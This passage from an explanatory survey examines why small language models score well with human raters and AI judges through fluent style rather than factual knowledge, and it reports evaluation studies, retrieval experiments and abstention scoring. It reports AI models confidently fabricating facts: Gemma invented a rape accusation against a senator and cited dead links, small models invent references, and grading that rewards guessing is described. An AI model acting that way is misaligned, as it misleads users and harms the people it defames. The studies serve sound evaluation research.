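Closed-book and causal tests check a model's answers against an answer key. Developers also compare chatbots by asking people, or other language models, which of two answers is better. A small model can do well in these comparisons without knowing much, because writing well takes far fewer parameters than storing facts, and raters often reward good writing whether or not it is true.

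### Grammar, meaning and facts by model size

In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 33 billion parameters. They measured grammar with BLiMP, which the BabyLM challenge also uses. For meaning, they averaged scores on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. Their main test of factual knowledge was TriviaQA, which the models answered closed-book.

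| Model | Grammar (chance 50%) | Meaning (chance about 44%) | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 79% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 48% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 42% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 81% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81% | 74% | 74% |

The smallest model came within 4 points of the best 32-billion-parameter model on grammar, but it did no better than guessing on meaning and answered almost none of the trivia questions. Grammar scores also don't show which of two similar-sized models knows more. Falcon3 10B scored 83% on grammar and 19% on trivia, far behind Llama 3.1 8B, although differences in answer format may explain part of that gap.

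Collado-Montañez and colleagues found that model size explained 81% of the variation in their overall factual score but only about half of the variation in their overall language score, which includes the tests of meaning. The factual score also rose twice as steeply with size. These figures understate the contrast, because the factual score averages TriviaQA with three versions of TruthfulQA, on which a model can score higher by knowing less. That average rose only from 23% for SmolLM2 135M to 43% for Qwen2.5 32B.

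BLiMP tests only whether a model can recognise good sentences. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, showed that models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write coherent prose if the subject matter is narrow enough. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know, and trained small models only on these stories. To keep the stories varied, they built each one around three words picked at random from a list of about 1,500.

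In one test, the models continued a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A model with 28 million parameters wrote that the soup was bitter and that Tom found her some bread and cheese instead. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had Tom explain that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter".

GPT-4 graded the continuations out of 10. Among models with eight layers, the narrowest scored 6.1 for grammar and 4.5 for consistency with the opening of the story. A version with layers 12 times as wide scored 8.6 and 9.3, so consistency improved nearly twice as much as grammar. A model with 1 million parameters continued a story in which Lucy's ladder falls and leaves her stuck on a wall. When a park ranger shouts to her, she replies "I'm going to help!" and the two go off to have fun in the park. The sentences are mostly grammatical, but they don't fit with Lucy being stuck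 and needing help herself.

The same model failed every prompt that tested simple facts, while one with 33 million parameters completed most of them correctly. Children's stories repeat these facts constantly, such as that tired children go to bed. The stories also use easy English, and *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) recommends a newer collection with more varied grammar. The parameter counts in *TinyStories* are therefore a minimum for simple fiction, and a general-purpose model needs more parameters.

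### Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad collection contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 examples from Discord chatbots.

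About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Two identical models would score at least 50% on this measure, and more if raters often called a tie, so the figure does not show that raters preferred the imitation. The result was still a large improvement on the original models, which often failed to follow the instructions. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

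The results on closed-book questions were very different. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries.

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad collection of conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 examples resembling the test questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The broad collection did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, programming or school mathematics either, and adding more of it did not help. Starting from a larger base model raised all of these scores.

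The models may have scored lower on Natural Questions without forgetting facts. The test requires an exact answer, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. The 6,000 tailored examples can have covered only a tiny share of the facts in the test, so they probably raised scores mostly by teaching the models to give short, direct answers. The firmer finding is that tens of thousands of good answers on a wide range of subjects produced no measurable gain in knowledge.

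One prompt asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker would need to know the subject, or spend time looking it up, to judge which answer was more accurate. The researchers had left programming questions out of the comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

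### Why the style transfers and the facts do not

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13-billion-parameter model came to resemble ChatGPT. For comparison, they measured how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt resembled each other.

| Measure | Before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
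| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation of answer length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The tone had already reached 99% after 20 million tokens.

This result follows from how the models learn. Imitation training applies the usual next-word penalty to ChatGPT's answers. Opening overviews, numbered lists and a confident tone recur in thousands of these answers, so the model quickly learns to produce them. A particular fact may appear only once, whereas models in the experiments on invented biographies needed hundreds of exposures to store facts reliably. If one training answer gives 1935 as the year the Jubilee Bridge opened, a model that has not already stored the year will hardly learn it from that example, but it can learn to answer a question about a bridge by confidently stating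 a year. Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitating a better-informed model can therefore teach a weaker one to guess. In their view, this stage of training mainly teaches a model to draw on what it learned in pre-training.

Training a small model on a larger one's output, a form of distillation, can transfer knowledge under other conditions. Eldan and Li's training set came entirely from larger models, and their small models learned the everyday facts repeated in it. Developers with access to the larger model can also train on its probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than a finished answer. Neither method gives the small model more room to store facts. In Li's comparison of open models, reasoning scores climbed quickly while factual recall at a given size hardly rose, so distillation has not produced a general rise in the number of facts that newer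 small models can recall.

### Long wrong answers and short right ones

The imitation study compared whole models, which differ in many ways at once. Wu and Aji (2023) varied length, grammar and factual accuracy separately in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. In a version with major errors, the advice for dealing with stress was to drink ten cups of coffee a day and take up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

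The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts"), and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two versions have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win this share of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected share = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

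| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

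The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the false answer should win 58% of the time. The experts reversed the order, and by their ratings the short correct answer should win 69% of the time. GPT-4 also rated the short correct answer above the one with major errors, but below the one with minor errors. Both language models rated major errors more favourably than bad grammar. These judges would rate a small model that writes flawless English about Floga above one that gives sound advice in broken English.

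Some preference for length is reasonable, because the instructions to the language models listed level of detail as a criterion and a longer answer can contain more useful advice. Neither reason justifies preferring false detail. The expert ratings are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and their expertise was in English, not in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 noticeably better at judging accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings, possibly because the workers did not check the facts.

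The number of references can mislead people in the same way as length. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored answers in three rounds and tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also missed factual errors. This habit can inflate the scores of small models, which can fill a reference list with works that do not exist.

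### Adjusting a ranking for style

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference into a probability. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisers of the site added a term for style:

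P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + … + γ₄*z*₄)

The four *z* values compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, *z* is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. The regression finds the β and γ that together best predict the votes. It can separate the two effects because the same model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ captures that advantage instead of the model's β.

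Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, a one-unit increase in the rescaled length measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

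The adjustment lowered the rankings of two models that companies had released as smaller versions of their main ones. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. The developers have not published these models' sizes, so this is only suggestive evidence about small models.

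LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, so adjusting for length could take away credit the model deserves. The adjustment also can't detect a wrong answer that has the same length and formatting as a right one, because every *z* is then zero and a vote for the wrong answer counts in full. The adjusted ranking therefore measures visitors' preferences at equal length and formatting rather than factual accuracy.

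The organisers have kept revising the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site returned to an unadjusted ranking for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began correcting votes from ordinary chats for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.

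### AI judges and formatting

Many developers use language models as judges because they are faster and cheaper than people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five such judges compared answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the Markdown version. To test whether it was simply easier to read, the researchers showed 30 of the pairs to two people, who chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two people and 30 pairs are too few to estimate human preference precisely.

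The order of the answers had little effect on the same judges, whereas GPT-4 and Claude-1 had favoured the first answer in Wu and Aji's experiment. Developers may have reduced one bias without noticing another. The size of the formatting bias depends on how researchers measure it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested judges by putting a bullet point in front of one of two identical answers, and notes that the result depends on the length of the text. A bias measured on one-line answers may not apply to whole pages.

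These tests hold the content constant, so a judge that prefers the formatted answer makes no factual mistake. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) instead pairs correct answers with wrong ones written in a more persuasive style. In one pair, about what happens to hair and fingernails after death, the correct answer plainly states that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one begins "It is an indisputable fact that". Another wrong answer cites a 2021 paper as evidence that phones die if people charge them past 100%. A judge has to know the fact or look it up to choose correctly.

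*Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with results on a large set of more concrete tests and found no correlation. A developer who picks the version of a small model that an AI judge likes best may therefore be picking the one with the best-presented answers.

### Changing the facts and keeping the prose

Some automated methods are meant to measure factual accuracy itself. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested them by corrupting correct answers step by step while keeping the text fluent. They had a language model paraphrase 100 answers from Natural Questions, then write four increasingly false versions of each. In an answer about American independence, the date of the Declaration first changed from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The year then became 1781, the federal holiday became "an unofficial event", and in the last version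 the colonies escaped from Spanish rule.

A good measure should fall with each step. The researchers compared two approaches. In the first, a language model judged an answer's factual accuracy directly. In the second, a program called RAGAS split the answer and a reference answer into single claims and checked them against each other. Its score is again F1, calculated here from precision (the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports) and recall (the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers):

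F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer makes ten claims and the reference supports eight, precision is 0.8. If those eight cover half of the reference's 16 claims, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. A wrong date lowers the score even when the sentence containing it is fluent.

The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the level of corruption, where −1 would be perfect.

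| Method | Correlation with level of corruption |
|---|---|
| Direct judging, Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 |
| Direct judging, Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 |
| Direct judging, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 |
| Claim by claim, Gemma 3 12B with a separate checking model | −0.82 |
| Claim by claim, Llama 3.3 70B with a separate checking model | −0.83 |
| Claim by claim, RAGAS with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 |

The RAGAS score fell from 1 for the paraphrases to about 0.2 for the most corrupted answers, which kept about a fifth of the facts. Model size made little difference to the claim-by-claim method, probably because comparing two statements does not require knowing which is true. A mid-sized model can therefore check facts it could not have recalled.

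In some answers, the corruption left the main point intact or made the text contradict itself. The false versions also kept most of the wording of the correct paraphrase, which makes them easier to compare with the reference than a real model's answer would be. This matters because, in *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five factuality measures on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of the source document. The measures also gave conflicting results and often misjudged how accurate a system was. Researchers should check a sample of a measure's results by hand before using it on a small model.

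### How confident readers become

Raters usually compare two answers, but a chatbot user sees one and has to decide whether to believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and the questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. Participants saw each model's explanation but not the probability the model assigned to its answer.

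The researchers used the AUC to measure how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

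A second experiment varied tone and length separately. Responses began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

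Most participants knew little about the subjects. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Distrusting the model therefore helped little without some knowledge of the subject.

Readers can judge answers better, however, when a chatbot's tone matches its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a chatbot by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps only to the extent that the model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues did not compare models by size, so their results cannot show whether these effects are stronger or weaker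 for small models. If a small model writes explanations of the same length and tone as a large model's but is wrong more often, readers' estimates of its accuracy will be further off.

### What ratings can measure

LMSYS itself argues that style is part of quality, and many chatbot requests, such as for a polite email or a clearer paragraph, have no factual answer. The crowd workers in the imitation study were right that the tuned models followed instructions far better than the original ones. The tuned models also produced less toxic text, a benefit that required no new facts. A high rating is good evidence that a small model is pleasant and useful for tasks like writing emails, but weak evidence that it knows facts such as when a bridge opened.

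Another reply is that raters would judge facts better if they could search or see a reference answer. The available evidence supports this only indirectly, because none of the experiments cited here gave a reference answer to some human raters and withheld it from others. Wu and Aji's experts checked facts more carefully than the crowd raters and penalised major errors more heavily. The programs that check text claim by claim did well when they had a reference to compare against. Steyvers and colleagues told the people rating short trivia answers not to look anything up, so their results show how people judge unaided.

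Researchers could test the effect of style directly by asking a small and a large model for the years of minor bridges, then rewriting the answers to the same length, format and tone. Half of the raters would see only the two answers, and the other half would also see the correct year and its source. If the large model led only in the second group, the first group would be rating something other than knowledge. If the second group still favoured longer answers once the original style was restored, a reference alone would not be enough, and raters would need to grade accuracy separately before seeing the full text.

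## Small models in use, with and without outside sources of fact

In ordinary use, people ask a small model questions that no researcher has selected, and they often can't check the reply. The model may also have documents to work from, which changes how much world knowledge it needs.

### A false accusation from Gemma

At a US Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn raised a false story that Google's open model Gemma had produced about a conservative activist. The next day she wrote to Google's chief executive with a second example, about herself. According to Blackburn (2025), Gemma answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" by describing misconduct involving a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Nobody had ever made such an accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma also cited links to news articles as support, but the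 links led to error pages or unrelated stories.

On 31 October, Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. VentureBeat quotes the company's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use Google had never intended. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface. VentureBeat identifies the model as Gemma 3, but neither its report nor Blackburn's letter gives the size. Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so this one may have been small or mid-sized.

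Google gave a fuller explanation on 6 November in a letter obtained by Axios and quoted in *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). The company said that all language models make such errors. It argued that problems arise when consumers use small open models "which are not designed to be factual assistants" and when a question contains a misleading premise. Blackburn objected in a press release, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not fabricate an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that the fault was avoidable.

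The comparison shows that a language model can answer this question without fabricating, but it doesn't show why Gemini did better. Gemini may have stored more facts about the senator, decline more readily or have searched the web, and each explanation suggests a different remedy for Gemma. Missing knowledge can't be the whole cause of Gemma's fabrication, because a model that has stored nothing about a person can still reply that it knows of no accusation. The Gemma 3 models' tendency to answer instead of declining probably mattered at least as much. The 4-billion-parameter version's AA-Omniscience results show the same tendency.

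### Seven tasks at a Swiss hospital

Hospitals have a strong reason to use small models, because privacy rules often prevent them from sending patient records to an outside service. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on stored French-language records at Lausanne University Hospital. Two have 8 billion parameters, one has 10 billion, and three mid-sized models have 14 to 24 billion. The models had only their instructions and the text in the prompt, without worked examples or search.

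The table shows five of the seven tasks. F1 is again the combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Best of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact in a discharge letter | 500 letters | F1 0.998 | F1 0.998 (the same model) |
| Find names, dates and other personal details | 3,687 records | F1 0.20 | F1 0.34 (three models) |
| List side effects of immune therapy | 400 letters | F1 0.21 | F1 0.35 (Phi4 14B) |
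| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Invented content in 1 | Invented content in none (Mistral 24B) |
| Summarise letters for doctors | 40 letters | Word-overlap score 0.17 | 0.17 (the same model) |

The test used a long medical letter with two sentences planted far apart in it, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple". The model had to give the dinosaur's colour. No model could have stored the answer, so the task tests only whether a model can find and combine facts in a supplied text. Llama 3.1 8B did this almost perfectly.

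Recognising a telephone number takes no medical facts, so the poor results on personal details don't indicate missing knowledge either. Five of the six models scored zero on names, while Mistral scored 0.84. Meditron3 8B, a medical version of Llama, gave "John Doe" as the name in every record, and Xu and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid real names. Training on the task helped far more than general knowledge or size. A much smaller model of an older type, trained on 3,010 of the hospital's own documents, scored 0.94 across all the categories.

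Another failure was mechanical, in that Meditron3-Phi4, the medical version of Phi4, stopped its translations after 1,000 tokens. Clinicians also found invented content in 11 of its 20 letters, compared with 2 of 20 for Phi4. The low summary scores are harder to interpret, because scoring by shared words penalises good summaries that are worded differently.

Listing side effects depends more on medical knowledge. The letter reports what happened to the patient, but the model has to recognise which category each complaint belongs to. Llama 3.1 8B matched the best models on colitis and pancreatitis but scored zero on heart problems, diabetes and joint complaints. Doctors probably refer to colitis by name more consistently than joint complaints, which they can describe in many ways.

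The last two tasks were writing notes that patients could understand and suggesting diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians were dissatisfied with the tone and readability of the patient notes, and none of the models' notes scored as easier to read than the original letters on an automatic readability measure. For the diagnosis task, three clinicians judged each model's suggestions for ten neurology cases. No model, including the one with 24 billion parameters, earned a "satisfied" rating on any criterion.

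Diagnosis comes closest to testing stored medical knowledge, but it also requires a model to interpret notes, test results and examination findings together. Giving the models the relevant treatment guidelines with each case would have helped to separate knowledge from interpretation. Xu and colleagues did not run a much larger model on the same records, so their study can't show how much size would help. They cite earlier work in which summaries by GPT-4 had invented or missing details in about 40% of cases.

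### How retrieval works

The usual remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Before anyone asks a question, the program splits a collection such as Wikipedia into short passages and indexes them. When someone asks what year the Jubilee Bridge opened, the program turns the question into a search query and uses it to rank the passages.

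One common ranking method, BM25, gives a passage points for each query word it contains. Rare words like "jubilee" count for more than common ones like "year", and the method adjusts for a passage's length. Another, dense retrieval, converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It can match "opened" with "inaugurated", which BM25 can't. The program then puts the few highest-ranked passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them or declines to answer.

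Errors can occur at any of these steps. The collection may not mention the bridge, the search may return a different Jubilee Bridge, or the model may misread a correct passage. The model may also ignore the passage and answer from memory.

### Training a model to forget names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent that last error by training models that have few facts to remember. A program replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. Each name kept its label throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so a model could follow a story about someone without learning anything lasting about that person. Dates and numbers stayed in the text. The researchers estimate that the program caught about 87% of the names.

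They trained five pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one model in each pair on the ordinary text and the other on the anonymised version. They then trained every model briefly on examples of each test. Before a knowledgeless model answers a question, the program replaces the names in the question and passage with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

The table shows results on SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, for models trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

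| Parameters | Standard, closed-book | Standard, with paragraph | Knowledgeless, closed-book | Knowledgeless, with paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 11% | 15% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 360 million | 19% | 20% | 0.9% | 22% |
| 1 billion | 33% | 54% | 1.7% | 58% |
| 1.7 billion | 33% | 56% | 1.8% | 60% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 51% | 1.9% | 54% |

Supplying the paragraph helped the two smallest standard models by 4 points or less, but the models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters by more than 20. The nanochat experiments showed a similar divide, and a 561-million-parameter model there could rarely copy an answer from a passage. Below a certain size or amount of training, looking facts up does little good because the model can't read well enough to use them. Size alone doesn't guarantee good reading, since the 3-billion-parameter model did worse with the paragraph than the next two smaller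 models. It may have needed more training text than the others.

The knowledgeless models recalled almost nothing but did slightly better than their twins when given the paragraph. One explanation is that they had no stored answer to conflict with the one in the paragraph. The labels may also make reading easier, since they mark every name as a person or a place. Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied how they anonymised the text at the answering stage. Other ways of disturbing the training text, such as shuffling the names, brought only marginal gains.

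### When the search finds nothing useful

The researchers next had BM25 search Wikipedia for the passages. They used the pair with 1.7 billion parameters, now trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Standard | Knowledgeless | Relative gain | Share declined (standard, knowledgeless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% | 11%, 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% | 10%, 17% |
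| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% | 13%, 20% |

Cohen and colleagues claim gains of 20% to 25%, which matches the results on the two question sets but not on FEVER. The Natural Questions figures also aren't comparable with those from their reading tests, where the standard model scored only 23.8 even when given the right text. A search can't do better than supplying the right text, so the two experiments must differ in set-up or scoring.

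When the search missed the necessary passage, the standard model's F1 fell from 86 to 54 and the knowledgeless model's from 89 to 63. Since most real questions about minor bridges concern facts that few pages mention, searches will often fail on the questions where a small model depends on them most. The experiment did not test passages that state something false.

In a further test, the models could answer with or without searching. The standard model searched on only 41% of the Natural Questions, and 21.5% of its answers lacked support in the evidence. The knowledgeless model searched on 56%, and 13.2% of its answers lacked support. This suggests that a small model with some stored facts often answers from memory when it should search.

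The knowledgeless model, however, scored 44.9 on Natural Questions both when the program searched for every question and when the model skipped the search for 44% of them. This is puzzling, because it could hardly have known the answers to the questions it skipped. It may have skipped mainly questions that it would have missed even with a search, or the score may leave out questions it declined to answer.

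### Why guessing pays

A model that finds no answer should decline, but ordinary grading rewards guessing. Suppose a model can correctly give the opening years of 200 out of 1,000 bridges. For each of the other 800, it can narrow the year to ten equally likely candidates, so a guess has a 10% chance of being right. The table compares two ways of handling those 800.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
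|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 280 | 720 | 0 | 280 | −440 |
| Decline | 200 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

Under the no-penalty grading that most benchmarks use, guessing scores 80 points more, even though it adds nine false dates for every true one.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state how sure a model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

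*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering gains points on average only when *p* is greater than *t*, the stated confidence. AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point corresponds to *t* = 0.5. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and each guess about a bridge would lose 2.6 points on average.

The scheme works only if a model can estimate *p*. OpenAI argues in its article on the research that this may be easier for a small model than for a large one. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge each question separately. The argument is sound for subjects a model knows nothing about. But small models know many subjects partially, and on those they face the same difficulty as large ones.

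### Questions about things that do not exist

Asking a model about invented things directly tests whether it declines to answer when it should. For *PHANTOMBENCH* (2026), Jung and Gonen created more than 60,000 such things by recombining parts of real terms and names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and two fragments of real names became the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of over 2 trillion tokens of text. Jung and Gonen object that most earlier tests with artificial concepts, a group that includes HalluLens (2025), cover few fields or rely on a language model to invent the concepts.

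They asked each model whether the thing exists, what it means, when it originated and where. Another language model judged whether each reply declined to answer, and a reply that said the thing does not exist counted as declining. Any other reply is wrong, so the hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model did not decline. The table averages this rate over the four kinds of question.

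| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 74% |

Larger models did not consistently fabricate less. In the Qwen3 family, the fabrication rate fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion, and the larger Llama model fabricated more than the smaller one. The Llama result fits OpenAI's argument that more knowledge can make an unfamiliar subject harder to recognise, but the drop from Qwen3 1.7B to 14B goes against it. The rate differed more between families than between sizes, which suggests that later training has a strong influence. Families also differed on AA-Omniscience, where Gemma 3 4B declined to answer far less often than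 Llama 3.1 8B.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines too many questions. Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B were among the models least likely to fabricate, but they also declined more questions about common, real things. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on invented terms but be useless. Jung and Gonen also inspected 64 refusals by hand and found false claims about related subjects in 17%.

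The wording of the question made a large difference. Qwen3 32B fabricated an answer for 8% of the invented names when asked whether the thing exists, but for 43% when asked where it happened or was located, which presumes that it exists. This supports Google's remark about misleading premises in general, but the remark is a weak defence in the senator's case, because Gemma was asked whether there had been an accusation, which does not presume one. Even when asked plainly whether the invented items existed, Gemma 3 12B treated 33% of the terms and 48% of the names as real.

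Reasoning before answering did not stop models from making up facts. GPT-OSS 20B, a mid-sized reasoning model, almost always recognised that an invented name was fake when asked whether it existed. But when asked where it was located, the model made up an answer 80% of the time with low reasoning effort and 68% with medium effort. The 68% figure excludes replies that ran too long to reach an answer.

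Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects, as it did in the hospital study. MedGemma 4B fabricated answers about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. A medical version of Mistral did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and a legal version did much worse on legal terms (90% against 64%).

Users rarely ask about invented things such as the Battle for Wagner, but they do ask about obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data, how often models declined questions about invented things correlated at 0.76 with how often they declined questions about rare real things, but at only 0.32 for common ones. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to how a model will handle questions about little-known real things, such as an obscure bridge, although declining is often the wrong response to those questions.

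Search can help a model decline questions about made-up names, because those names return no matches. Jung and Gonen noticed this in commercial chatbots that search the web. They warn that a rare real term may return a few poor matches, that searches in languages other than English find less, and that hospitals and other sensitive users may not permit web searches.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

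Instead of having a small model decline a question, a program can send the question to a larger model when the small model's confidence, usually the probability it gave to its answer, is below a threshold. This saves money only if the small model still answers a good share of the questions, and it protects users only if the confidence is low when the answer is wrong.

There are two ways to judge such a confidence score. The first is whether its values are right on average, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

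ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The second is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which the AUC measures. How well a program does at passing on questions depends mostly on the AUC, because the program can use any confidence threshold. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with supplied text, the standard version of the models trained on 10 billion tokens had an ECE of 0.115 and an AUC of 0.76, while the knowledgeless version had an ECE of 0.083 and an AUC of 0.80.

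In an invented example with an AUC of about that size, a small model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. At one possible threshold, the program keeps 280 of the 400 right answers and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. It passes the other 540 questions to a larger model, which answers 80% of them correctly.

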